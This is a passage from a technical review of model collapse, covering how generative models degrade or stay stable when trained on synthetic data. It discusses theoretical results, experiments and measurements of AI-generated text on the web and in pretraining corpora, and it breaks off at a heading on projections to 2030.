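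Suppose a generator draws in two styles equally often, and people shown one picture in each style choose the first style two times out of three. The table gives the less popular style's share of pictures if each model trains only on the chosen pictures.

| Pictures per choice | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 14% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 37% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Very many | 33% | 3% | 0.1% |

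A third of people's choices favoured the second style, and it still nearly vanishes. Offering more pictures speeds this up.

Ferbach and colleagues observed the effect in an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images and used a classifier in place of human judges to select 2,500 to keep. When the reward was the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model ended up generating almost nothing but aeroplanes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence, whichever class it chose. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became more and more unequal.

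Real data limits the loss. When real images made up two thirds of the training data and chosen images the rest, the classes stayed roughly equal and the reward still rose a little before it settled. In the example with two styles and four pictures per choice, the same mixture would keep the less popular style at about 44 per cent indefinitely. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the models stay within a fixed distance of the real distribution if chosen images make up less than 1/*K* of the data, where *K* is the number of images people choose from. With four images the limit is a quarter, but the example is stable with a third, so the condition is stricter than necessary.

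This protection weakens if some of the people selecting the data are malicious. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested deliberately misleading selections on CIFAR-10. Adding real images moved the generated images back towards the real distribution, but a limited number of them did not defeat the attack.

### Filtering, generating, rewriting and editing

The amount of real content in synthetic data varies a great deal, though people often discuss such data as if it were one thing. Developers who generate documents from scratch give a model a topic or an instruction, and the model supplies everything else. They then filter out the worst documents. When a model rewrites a real page, perhaps as a textbook passage or a set of questions and answers, the subject matter comes from the page. Editing single tokens in a real text changes even less.

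Filtering cannot add anything that the generator never produces. Even a perfect verifier would not lower the error floor in *A Tale of Tails*, because it would have no examples of the missing items to accept. Rewriting real pages avoids this problem as long as the pages include the rare items and the model keeps them in its versions.

In *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured how much synthetic text harms language models by pretraining them on five mixtures of human and synthetic text. They tested the models on 22 kinds of human writing, two of which appear in the table.

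| Share of synthetic text | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Perplexity on European Parliament proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 24.3 | 30.7 |
| Second | 25.9 | 35.0 |
| Third | 27.6 | 42.0 |
| Fourth | 30.7 | 56.3 |
| Highest | 46.1 | 129.8 |

Perplexity rose with every step, and by far the most at the last one. There was only one round of training, so the damage did not come from models learning repeatedly from their own output. Zhu and colleagues found that the synthetic text covered only a small part of the range of human text and overused certain short phrases. Selecting the better synthetic documents did little to correct this, which counts against the view that selection matters most.

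Zhu and colleagues propose editing human text instead. A trained model goes through a real document and resamples only the tokens to which it gives a high probability. It leaves the surprising words, which carry most of the information about rare cases, unchanged. They prove that the error in a regression model stays below a finite limit with this method, and they report better models in pretraining, continued pretraining and fine-tuning. However, the method needs human text to start from. Resampling a predictable word will often give the same word, so the method probably improves a dataset more than it enlarges it.

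Researchers have also tried changing the training loss rather than the data. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that introduced truncated cross-entropy, a loss that reduces the weight of tokens the model already predicts with high confidence. Generated text contains many such tokens, so the method reduces the influence of that text without anyone having to detect it. Models trained this way could be trained on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they showed signs of collapse. The method delays collapse but does not prevent it, since no loss function can restore content that is missing from the data.

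This method discounts predictable text, whereas in the news experiment a model improved by keeping the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability. The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. A news article has a fairly narrow range of good summaries, so a probable one is more likely to be right. In pretraining, a model has to learn the whole range of human writing, and training mainly on the most predictable text would narrow the range it learns.

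### Pretraining on rewritten text

Rephrased and augmented web pages commonly contribute tens of billions to trillions of tokens to pretraining, according to *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), which describes Nvidia's software for generating datasets.

The evidence suggests that rephrased text works best as a supplement to natural text. Greco and colleagues summarise *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* as finding that rephrased text lets models reach a given loss with fewer tokens when developers mix it with natural text, but not when they use it alone. The benefit more likely comes from variety, because a page and its rephrased version state the same facts in different ways. If rephrased pages were better than the originals, a model trained on them alone should learn faster too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, found in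 *The Synthetic Data Playbook* (2026) that the choice and diversity of rewriting instructions strongly affect how well the trained models perform.

Nvidia's software addresses the same concern by letting users specify in advance how often each audience, subject or purpose should occur. The program inserts these into the instructions it sends to the model. Automatic checks and grading by other models then remove bad records. Nvidia has used the software for datasets behind its Nemotron models, including ones that teach models to write code and use tools. Specifying the mix in advance counteracts a generator's tendency to produce typical output, much like the quota for each handwritten digit, but it protects only the categories that users list. Greco and colleagues have an interest in presenting synthetic data as useful, since their employer develops the software.

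Nearly all the large-scale evidence covers a single round, in which an existing model writes or rewrites text and a new model trains on it. Such evidence can show that a dataset is useful now, but not what would happen if each new model produced the data for its successor for ten rounds. The tests by Yi and colleagues cover many rounds, but with tiny models and verifiers that had access to much more real data than the generators.

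One advantage of rewriting is that a model's mistakes don't pass into the next model's source material, as long as every new model rewrites the original human pages. A developer could lose this advantage without noticing if a crawler collects rewritten pages from the web, because new models would then be rewriting pages that already contain earlier models' mistakes.

### Shared blind spots and biased selection

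The earlier calculation assumed a fixed chance of catching each error. Suppose a developer adds a second verifier with the same error rates as the first. If the two verifiers make mistakes independently, 567 right answers and 12 wrong ones pass both checks, and the accuracy of the accepted answers rises from 91 to 98 per cent. If they make the same mistakes, the accuracy stays at 91 per cent. Models trained on similar web text probably share many mistakes, so a panel of several such models may be much less reliable than it looks.

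High scores on synthetic data cannot rule out such blind spots. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, used 32,200 images that four generators had produced to match real photographs. As a deliberate worst case, they constructed a classifier that was wrong on at most 0.5 per cent of the synthetic images and on 99.25 per cent of the real ones. Among ordinarily trained classifiers, those that did better on synthetic images also tended to do better on real ones. But a developer can't tell from synthetic images alone whether a classifier will fail on real ones, which is a good reason to test a verifier on real examples before relying on it.

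Selection can also do harm when every example it keeps is correct. A verifier might reject the most extreme tenth of the samples from a bell curve because they look like errors, which would cut the variance by 38 per cent. If each model trains only on the accepted samples from the one before, about 9 per cent of the original variance is left after five rounds. If the accepted samples instead accumulate alongside the real data in batches of equal size, 56 per cent is left. Keeping the old data therefore matters a great deal when the verifier is biased. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) cites a 2026 result by Qiao and colleagues that biased selection of examples can speed up collapse.

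Zhang and Chen studied the selection of variables. Statisticians with thousands of possible inputs often shortlist those most closely related to the outcome and fit a model to only those. One of Zhang and Chen's datasets has 4,088 measurements of gene activity for only 71 samples. They used each model's predictions as the outcome for the next round. The rankings of the inputs drifted, and relevant genes dropped off the shortlist. Even models that then trained on real outcomes did worse, because they could not use those genes.

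More data does not solve this problem if an irrelevant gene has overtaken a relevant one in the underlying ranking, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong ranking. Accumulation can prevent the loss if the older data keeps the relevant genes ahead. Keeping real outcomes for a fixed share of the samples also helps, because part of the ranking then still depends on the real relationship.

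## How much real data must keep arriving

Keeping old data can stop errors from growing without limit, but in the regression and bell curve results it never makes later models better than the first. Whether new real data must keep arriving therefore depends on the goal. The old data may be enough to keep later models close to the truth, but getting closer requires information that isn't in the models' own output.

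### When keeping the old data is enough

In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Daniel Barzilai and Ohad Shamir studied the more modest goal for maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that give the training data the highest probability. Language model pretraining approximates this method. Their theorem covers accumulation with *n* examples per round and no fresh real data.

Dey and Donoho had already proved a ceiling on the error for a fixed number of rounds and ever larger batches. That left open what happens as the number of rounds grows and the real share approaches zero. Barzilai and Shamir proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the parameters after *T* rounds are no further from the true ones than

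C × √(log(4d/δ) / n)

where *d* is the number of parameters and *C* is a constant that depends on the family of models. The number of rounds does not appear, so the guarantee is as good for the thousandth model as for the second. The batches do have to be larger if there are more rounds, but only slightly. The required size is proportional to

(log T + 1)² × log²(7dT/δ)

For one parameter and 95 per cent confidence, going from ten rounds to a million multiplies the required batch size by about 135.

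The proof follows the same idea as the π²/6 result for regression, in which the random error of each new batch counts for less.

The theorem requires that the family of models contain the real distribution and that all its members give nonzero probability to the same examples. Small changes to the parameters must cause only small changes in the probabilities. Every parameter must also affect the data, since otherwise no amount of data could determine its value.

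Barzilai and Shamir believe that neural networks mostly meet these conditions, at least approximately. For instance, language models give every token some probability, so the same text is possible under all of them. The last condition seems doubtful for large networks, because changing many of their weights together often leaves the output unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover such networks, though they won't necessarily collapse.

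### A family that collapses in the second round

Barzilai and Shamir also constructed families of models that learn well from real data but collapse when synthetic data accumulates. In the simplest one, the real data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The models have a parameter α between 0 and ¼, whose true value is 0. Raising α moves some probability away from the top of the real range and puts a share α/2 of the probability between 2 and 3, where there is no real data. Half of that share goes into a narrow spike, which the fit can place anywhere in that interval. The spike narrows extremely quickly as α rises.

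With 1,000 real numbers, collapse can happen like this:

1. The largest real number is about 0.999. The best fit sets α to half the remaining gap, about 0.0005, so the first model is almost perfect.
2. This model generates 1,000 numbers. Each has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of landing between 2 and 3, so there is roughly a one in five chance that at least one does.
3. Suppose that one of them is 2.6. The next model trains on all 2,000 numbers, including every real one. It can put the spike on 2.6 and raise α until the spike is so narrow, and therefore so high, that the gain in likelihood on this one number outweighs the loss on the other 1,999.
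4. If α reaches ¼, an eighth of the second model's output falls between 2 and 3. The upper half of the real range gets only half the probability it should.

Larger batches don't help, because Barzilai and Shamir can choose a narrower spike for any batch size. They also constructed a more complicated family that doesn't depend on the batch size. This family takes more rounds to collapse as the batch size *n* grows, but the number of rounds can increase as slowly as log(log *n*).

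These examples disprove the claim that models never collapse if synthetic data is added to the real data. They give less reason to expect collapse in practice, because they rely on tiny changes in a parameter having enormous effects. Barzilai and Shamir doubt that similar examples exist without this sensitivity. The spike also depends on probability density having no upper limit for continuous data. The probability of a text can't exceed 1, which limits how much a language model can gain from fitting one strange document.

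### Adding fresh real data without labels

In both of these results, all the real data arrives in the first round. Turgeman and Tirer added fresh real data to the bell curve model under accumulation. Each new batch mixes real examples with output from the latest model, and nothing marks which is which. The next model takes its mean and variance from the whole pool.

They found an exact condition for the estimates to converge on the true values. For each round, multiply the real share of the new batch by that batch's share of the whole pool, then add up the results:

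Σ (real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of the pool) = ∞

The expected error tends to zero if this sum is infinite, but some error remains forever if it is finite. The same condition applies to the mean, the variance and the distance between the real and fitted distributions.

If all batches are the same size, each new batch makes up 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 of the pool when it arrives, and so on. If none of the new data is real, every term of the sum is zero, and the error stays bounded but never disappears. If 10 per cent is real, the sum is 0.1 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …), which grows without limit, so the error tends to zero.

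A shrinking real share can also be enough if it shrinks slowly. If the real share of the *t*-th new batch is 1/ln(t + 2), it is still about 7 per cent for the millionth batch, and the error tends to zero. If the share is 1/√t, it falls to 10 per cent by the hundredth batch and 0.1 per cent by the millionth. Some error then remains, because the terms of the sum shrink too quickly.

The table shows the expected squared error of the mean for large batches of equal size, calculated with Turgeman and Tirer's formulas. The first model's error is set to 1.

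| Real share of new batches | Round 10 | Round 100 | Round 1,000 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 | 1.645 |
| 10% | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1/√t | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.13 | about 0.12 |
| 1/ln(t + 2) | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 |

The long-run column is a poor guide to what a developer would see. With 10 per cent real data, the models get worse for the first few rounds and don't improve on the first model until about round 24. A ten-round experiment would look like a failure even though the error eventually disappears. With a real-data share of 1/√t, the error never disappears, but it stays lower than with a constant 10 per cent for more than a million rounds, because the early batches are mostly real.

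How quickly the error falls depends on whether most of the new data is real. If it is, the squared error is proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the size of the pool. This is the same rate as with only real data, although the error is larger by a constant factor. If the real share *r* is below one half, the squared error is proportional to

N^(−2r)

When exactly half of the new data is real, the squared error is proportional to log(*N*)/*N*, where *N* is the size of the pool. The rate changes at one half because fresh data has to correct errors already in the pool, which the models keep copying into new examples. With less fresh data, this correction is slower than the ordinary averaging out of noise. Halving the squared error takes a pool twice as large if most new data is real, 4 times as large if a quarter is real, 32 times as large if a tenth is real and about 10¹⁵ times as large if 1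 per cent is real.

These rates also show when identifying synthetic data is worthwhile. If 10 per cent of each new batch is real, the pool in round 1,000 contains about 101 batches' worth of real examples. A model trained only on those would have an error of about 0.01, compared with 0.50 for one trained on the whole pool. If most of the new data is real, removing the synthetic data reduces the error by at most a constant factor. The benefit is also small if hardly any new real data arrives, because there are few real examples to recover.

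### The same experiment with images

Turgeman and Tirer ran a similar experiment with diffusion models and CIFAR-10. The first model trained on 5,000 real images. Each later round added 5,000 images, a fixed share of them synthetic, until the pool held 45,000. The first model had a Fréchet inception distance of 33.8 (lower is better). The last column shows the distance for a model trained on only the real images from the final pool.

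| Synthetic share of new images | Distance in round 9 | Real images only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| 25% | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| 75% | above 27 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 39.7 | 33.8 |

Later models were better than the first model whenever some of the new images were real, but more synthetic data always made them worse. Without new real images, the distance rose in smaller and smaller steps, as the theory predicts.

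With 75 per cent synthetic images, however, the models stopped improving. The distance had fallen to 27.0 by round 3 and was no lower in round 9, even though the pool had tripled and contained 7,500 more real images. According to the theory, it should have kept falling. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple model and training method may be responsible. They ran each condition only once, and from round 4 they trained each model in this condition starting from the previous one instead of from scratch. Another possible explanation is that the theorem covers only random errors, while image models also make systematic ones.

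### Errors that don't average out

Suppose every model overestimates people's average height by 1 cm compared with its training data. If a share *r* of each new batch is real, the average height in the pool eventually settles at

(1 − r)/r × 1 cm

above the true value. That is 1 cm if half of the new data is real, 9 cm if a tenth is and 99 cm if a hundredth is. Accumulation delays this, so with 10 per cent real data the pool is off by only about 3 cm in round 100. But a larger sample does not reduce the error at all, because every model errs in the same direction.

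Sampling at a low temperature or excluding unlikely tokens also causes systematic errors. In the earlier example of biased sampling, each model's output had 90 per cent of the variance of its training data. Including real data in each new batch stops the variance from disappearing but doesn't fully restore it. If a tenth of each batch is real, the variance of the pool eventually settles at about 53 per cent of its original value. If half is real, it settles at about 91 per cent.

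Some systematic errors shrink as the dataset grows, but errors from a low temperature setting do not. In an example by Xu and colleagues, large enough datasets limited the bias.

*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) analyses a systematic error that occurs even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Developers usually stop a diffusion model's denoising process slightly early because the network's estimates become unstable near the end. This leaves a little noise in the image, and the next model learns that noise along with the content and adds some of its own.

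In their set-up, each model trains on a share *r* of fresh real data and takes the rest from the output of the model before it, with no older data kept. They proved that the models approach a fixed distribution, a mixture of increasingly noisy copies of the real one. Noise has been added once to a share *r* of the mixture, twice to a share r(1 − r), three times to a share r(1 − r)², and so on. The average is 1/*r* times, or ten times if a tenth of the data is fresh.

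Fine details suffer most. Khelifa and colleagues divide the shape of a distribution into components of increasing degree. Degree 1 is the mean, and higher degrees describe details such as tails and separate clusters. The share of a component of degree *n* that survives in the long run is

r × q / (1 − (1 − r) × q), where q = e^(−n × t₀/2)

Here t₀ measures how early the process stops. The table uses t₀ = 0.02 as an illustration.

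| Fresh real share | Degree 1 survives | Degree 10 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 90% |
| 50% | 98% | 83% |
| 10% | 91% | 49% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% |

An error that is barely noticeable in one round can therefore do a lot of damage if little fresh data arrives. Khelifa and colleagues propose stopping the process later with each round, so that t₀ shrinks towards zero, and prove that this eventually eliminates the accumulated noise if the models are otherwise perfect. This is similar to shrinking the bandwidth in kernel density estimation.

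Khelifa and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment supports the broader point about systematic errors more than it supports stopping early as the mechanism. Over eight rounds, the images lost fine detail, most of all when little of the data was fresh. Stopping early would have the opposite effect, because it leaves extra noise that adds fine-grained variation to an image. The paper attributes the lost detail to smoothing by the trained network, an error its idealised theory leaves out. Learning errors may therefore matter more than stopping early for these models. Many image generators also correct for the leftover noise, a step the theory doesn't include.

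### One human example per round

The idea that a little human data is enough to prevent model collapse reached the news in June 2026. In *The internet is full of AI slop*, Caswell (2026) reported for Tom's Guide that even tiny amounts might prevent models from degrading. The French site Techno-Science went further in *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?* (2026), reporting that a single human example among a vast amount of synthetic data would be enough. Both reports appear to be based on *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), a study of simple statistical models.

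Their models belong to the exponential families, which include bell curves and many other standard distributions. Each model trains on *M* examples from its predecessor and *m* from an outside source, and earlier data is discarded. Without the outside source, the models end up producing only a narrow set of outputs, as in the counting example. In several of the models they studied, adding a single outside example in every round prevented this, even with an unlimited number of synthetic ones. The Techno-Science article doesn't mention that the example has to be added every round.

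Avoiding this kind of collapse doesn't make the models accurate. Jangjoo and colleagues derived the long-run distribution of the parameters, which for a large *M* is proportional to

e^(−2m × D)

where *D* measures how far the model is from the outside source. When the goal is to estimate the mean of a bell curve, this works out to the accuracy of a model trained on just 2*m* real examples. With one real height per round and a spread of 7 cm, the models' average would typically be wrong by about 5 cm. With 100 real heights per round, it would be wrong by about half a centimetre.

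The number of synthetic examples affects only how long this takes. With a million synthetic heights and one real one per round, the models would take hundreds of thousands of rounds to drift that far. A developer who ran ten rounds wouldn't notice the drift or the benefit of the real example. The news reports were right about a mathematical result, but it gives developers little reason to think a handful of human documents could maintain the quality of a language model. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions they assumed are very different from those under which large neural networks operate.

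The formula also counts any outside data as real. If the supposedly human examples come from another model, the parameters settle around that model's distribution, which still prevents collapse but makes that model's errors permanent. This matters for web data, because some of the new text that a developer believes is human may be synthetic.

Jangjoo and colleagues found that regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values, can sometimes prevent collapse without any outside data. The models then settle around values with a low penalty, which may not reflect the real data. In a model of how often an event occurs, however, one standard penalty still let the estimated rate fall to zero. Adding a small amount of outside data prevented this.

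### Whether the number or the share matters

Under accumulation, the number of real examples stays constant while their share falls, so it is hard to tell whether the number or the share protects the models. Kazdan and colleagues varied the two separately. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on HelpSteer2, had it generate 100,000 answers, and kept the roughly 55,000 that were no longer than 512 tokens. Then they fine-tuned new models on different mixtures, with 128 to 12,000 real examples and up to about 40,000 synthetic ones.

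Both the number and the share of real examples affected the loss on real data. In separate analyses, the number explained 59 per cent of the variation in loss and the share explained 34 per cent. These figures overlap because adding real examples to a fixed amount of synthetic data also raises the real share.

With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding some synthetic examples lowered the loss, and the best number to add was also around 1,024. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always raised the loss. Removing all the synthetic data could lower the loss more than doubling the real data would.

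The threshold of 1,024 is specific to this experiment. The generator had been fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 before the mixtures were made, so its answers could pass on information from real examples that the smaller mixtures lacked. A developer with only 128 real examples would have to train the generator on those, and would probably benefit less from synthetic data. The experiment shows that a developer with plenty of real data can be better off without synthetic data, but it covers only one round, so it doesn't show how much fresh real data a long sequence of models needs.

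Quentin Bertrand and colleagues proved in 2024 that models remain stable if the first one is close enough to the real distribution and real data makes up a large enough share of the training data in every round. In their set-up, synthetic data doesn't accumulate, and Barzilai and Shamir note that most of each model's training data has to be real. The proof works only near the real distribution, so it may not cover a poor first model, and later models could then drift even with the same share of real data. Xie and Hu report a similar pattern in image models, with drift or collapse more likely when the first model is weak or the real share is very small.

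This condition is sufficient for stability, but models can be stable without it. Turgeman and Tirer's bell curves converge with any constant share of real data, because their estimates vary randomly around the truth and the old data stays in the pool. No single minimum share therefore applies to every model. The amount of fresh data needed depends on whether old data remains, how large the systematic errors are and how accurate the developer wants the model to be.

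### Giving real data more weight

A developer who can tell real and synthetic examples apart doesn't have to treat them equally. Hengzhi He, Shirong Xu and Guang Cheng worked out the best weights for a process in which each model trains on fresh real data and its predecessor's output, while older data is discarded. If *w* is the weight of the real batch, the squared error of an estimated mean changes as follows:

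new error = w² × error of the real batch + (1 − w)² × (old error + sampling error of the synthetic batch)

A large weight on real data wastes what the previous model learned from earlier real batches, while a small weight lets old errors persist. The table gives the long-run error for each mixture, scaled so that 1 is the error of a model trained only on the latest real batch.

| Real share of the data | Error with equal treatment | Best total weight for real data | Error with the best weight |
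|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 62% | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 28% | 0.28 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 10% | 0.10 |

With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best weight is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, about 0.618. The improvement is small in that case but large when most of the data is synthetic. All the errors are below 1 because some synthetic data helps here, as it did in the fresh data loop.

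If the developer keeps all the real data and can identify it, the best weight for the models' own output in this example is zero, because that output adds only noise to what the real data already contains. Output from a model trained on other real data can still deserve some weight, as in the regression example with two independent sources. In both cases the developer has to know where each training example came from, and Turgeman and Tirer consider it unrealistic to separate real and generated web data perfectly.

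## Which regime real training corpora resemble

How much the theorems matter in practice depends on how companies put their training data together. Schaeffer and colleagues make five assumptions about the pretraining of leading models:

1. The computing power behind each new model keeps growing.
2. So does the amount of training data.
3. The data gets better, because developers filter it more skilfully and newer models write better text.
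4. Synthetic data accumulates alongside real data, and nobody deletes the old data en masse.
5. The real share of all available data falls, though perhaps not to zero.

The first assumption has held up well so far. Meta trained its first Llama model on about 2,000 graphics processors, the second on 4,000 and the third on 16,000. Datasets grew even faster over the same period, but web text alone can't sustain that growth for long. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that collecting 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3, took 96 snapshots of the web.

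They also point out that very little is known about how Meta and other companies built their datasets. Most of the evidence on the remaining assumptions therefore comes from open datasets like FineWeb and from the web archive they were built from.

### From crawls to a corpus

That archive is Common Crawl, a nonprofit collection of public web pages that goes back to 2008. About once a month, its crawler gathers a new snapshot, which includes both pages from last week and pages from fifteen years ago. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) notes that developers of language models rely on filtered versions of it. To make one, a program extracts the text of each page, drops pages in unwanted languages, uses rules to filter out lists of links and other non-prose, and removes duplicates. The developers then add the result to what they kept from earlier snapshots.

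FineWeb has grown by accumulation. According to the dataset's changelog, Hugging Face added eight snapshots from 2024 to the existing ones and removed nothing except some domains, after a legal demand. The assumption that data accumulates is therefore accurate for archived text.

Accumulation is a less accurate description of the live web. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) studied 34,172 sites that had pages from both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. On 14 per cent of them, the later pages looked clearly more machine-written than the earlier ones. With the dates shuffled at random, only about 1 per cent of sites met the same criterion. Some owners had also revived abandoned web addresses and filled them with generated articles. A developer who crawled only today's web would therefore find that synthetic text had replaced some of the real text, which makes the old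 snapshots valuable.

How developers remove duplicates also affects the share of real data. Draschner, in a blog post on pretraining data, explains that FineWeb removes duplicates only within each snapshot, so the same article can appear up to 96 times. Removing duplicates across all snapshots erased up to 90 per cent of the tokens in older ones, and the resulting models did worse. A page that has been online since 2013 could have been copied into many more snapshots than one from last year, so keeping the copies gives extra weight to older text, nearly all of which humans wrote, without developers having to identify it.

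Developers can also filter much more strictly. To build a subset called FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had Llama 3 rate the educational value of about 500,000 pages from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings. Hugging Face's web article *FineWeb* reports that discarding everything below 3 removed 92 per cent of the data and left 1.3 trillion tokens. Models trained on the subset did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, which supports the assumption that data is improving, at least as measured by those tests. But Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nemotron-CC* that removing 90 per cent of the data leaves too little for a training run of 15 trillion tokens. They combined several classifiers and added rephrased text to get a larger dataset.

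### What a limited budget changes

A developer can store every snapshot and still lack the computing power to train on all of them. If the training budget stays constant, the result is fixed-budget accumulation. Training budgets have grown, so developers are somewhere between this regime and full accumulation. They also select their training data, whereas the experiments draw it at random.

Kazdan and colleagues compared the regimes in five settings: bell-curve fitting, kernel density estimation, linear regression, instruction fine-tuning, and pretraining on TinyStories. In the three statistical settings, they ran 100 rounds of 10 to 1,000 samples each. Under a fixed budget, the loss on real data was always higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement. The fixed-budget loss usually levelled off, while the loss under replacement typically kept rising. Their abstract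 calls the fixed-budget degradation "slow and gradual", which sounds worse than levelling off.

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet proved a theorem for this regime. The simplest case is easy enough to work out, though. Suppose the models estimate the mean of a bell curve whose spread is known, and set the first model's expected squared error to 1. Each later model adds two random errors to the pool. It has seen only a sample of the pool, and its output is itself a limited sample. Each error has a size of about 1, but the new batch makes up only 1/*k* of the pool when there are *k* batches, so the pool's own error rises by slightly less than 2/*k*². The latest model's error is the pool's error plus about 1 for the limited sample it trained on. With large batches, the total approaches

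π²/2 − 2 ≈ 2.93

| Regime | Round 4 | Round 10 | Round 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 4 | 10 | 100 | none |
| Fixed-budget accumulation | 2.27 | 2.65 | 2.90 | 2.93 |
| Accumulation | 1.42 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.645 |

The order matches what Kazdan and colleagues found. Their two descriptions can both be right, since the error is still rising slowly after ten rounds but has almost stopped rising by round 100. Much of the gap between the two kinds of accumulation is the ordinary effect of training on less data, which doesn't build up from round to round.

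Systematic errors, which every model adds in the same direction, build up as quickly under a fixed budget as under full accumulation, because a random sample has the same average composition as the pool. A fixed budget therefore neither causes a new kind of collapse nor protects against these errors.

### How much of the web is generated

Measurements of generated text on the web differ widely, partly because they count different things. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. It ran the text through Open Pangram, a detector that scores each page from 0 (human) to 1 (generated), and counted every page that scored at least 0.2.

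A separate estimate used only pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's launch. According to the Pew Research Center's methodology page, just 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, and these aren't a random subset. The detector also flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT, when humans presumably wrote nearly all pages. It agreed with a commercial version of the same detector on 96 per cent of pages, but because humans wrote most pages, two unrelated detectors with the same flagging rates would agree on about 90 per cent by chance.

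Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots, the latest from August 2026. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. They also corrected for the detectors' mistakes, using snapshots from before 2022 to estimate how often the detectors flag human-written pages and known generated text to estimate how often they miss generated ones.

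Others have measured only new material. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled newly archived English websites from each of 33 months, ending in May 2025. The marketing agency Graphite ran three detectors on more than 55,000 web articles, as reported in The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026). He and Govindan instead classified whole sites by the detector's scores on 15 pages from each.

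| Source | What they counted | Date | Generated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages in a snapshot | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | pages in that snapshot dated after ChatGPT's launch | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | pages with at least 500 characters, all languages | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | the same, English only | August 2026 | 33% |
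| Dolezal and colleagues | newly archived English websites | mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | new articles | since early 2025 | about half |
| He and Govindan | sites first archived that year with mostly generated prose | early 2026 | 21% |

The estimates for English pages, 10 and 33 per cent, differ widely even though both come from Common Crawl and rely mainly on the same detector. Correcting for missed pages explains only a little of the gap. Judging by their error rates, Visokay and colleagues would have reported roughly 27 per cent without that correction. Their minimum page length explains more. About 42 per cent of Common Crawl pages have too little text to qualify, and if none of those were flagged, the share of all pages would fall to about 16 per cent. The rest of the gap probably comes from Pew's stricter threshold and from differences in how the two teams extracted text. The higher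 figure is likely to be the better guide to training data, because developers also discard very short pages.

Most of these counts include human drafts revised with a language model, so they overstate how much text a model wrote from scratch. Only He and Govindan tried to exclude these revised drafts.

The estimates also appear to disagree about the trend. Graphite's share has been level since about January 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that growth sped up at about the same time, from 4.6 percentage points a year to 8.1. Both can be true, because if half of all new pages are generated, the share in each snapshot keeps rising towards half for years as new pages are added and old ones disappear. Graphite's share could also look level partly because detectors miss more of the text from newer models. He and Govindan suspect this is why their own figure fell after reaching 25 per cent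 for sites first archived in early 2025.

Generated text is also spread unevenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues found it on 30 per cent of .com pages but only about 6 per cent of .edu or .gov pages. Among the few hundred most central sites, such as the Internet Archive, the share was 12 per cent. A developer who favours well-connected or institutional sites therefore gets a higher share of human text without using a detector.

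### What survives filtering

The share of generated text in a training set also depends on how often it passes the quality filters compared with human text. If a share *s* of pages is generated, and the filters accept generated pages *m* times as often as human ones, the share afterwards is

s × m / (s × m + 1 − s)

When *s* is 24 per cent, it rises to 39 per cent if *m* is 2 and falls to 14 per cent if *m* is one half. Researchers have not settled which value of *m* is more accurate.

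Filters catch crude text, but fluent text can get past them. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) estimates that FineWeb's pipeline lets through only 3 per cent of the nonsense pages that one tool generates to trap AI crawlers. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rephrasing a document in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score from an educational classifier enough for it to pass. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a filter whose developers included synthetic text in their examples of high-quality writing, so it may well favour similar text from the web.

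He and Govindan come closest to measuring how much generated text survives filtering, because they kept only pages that passed the quality rules of Dolma, an open training dataset. Of the 117,069 sites they sampled from 2020 to 2026, 7.3 per cent had mostly generated prose. But they counted sites, and a site with 20,000 generated recipes contributes far more training text than one with 15 pages.

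### A projection to 2030

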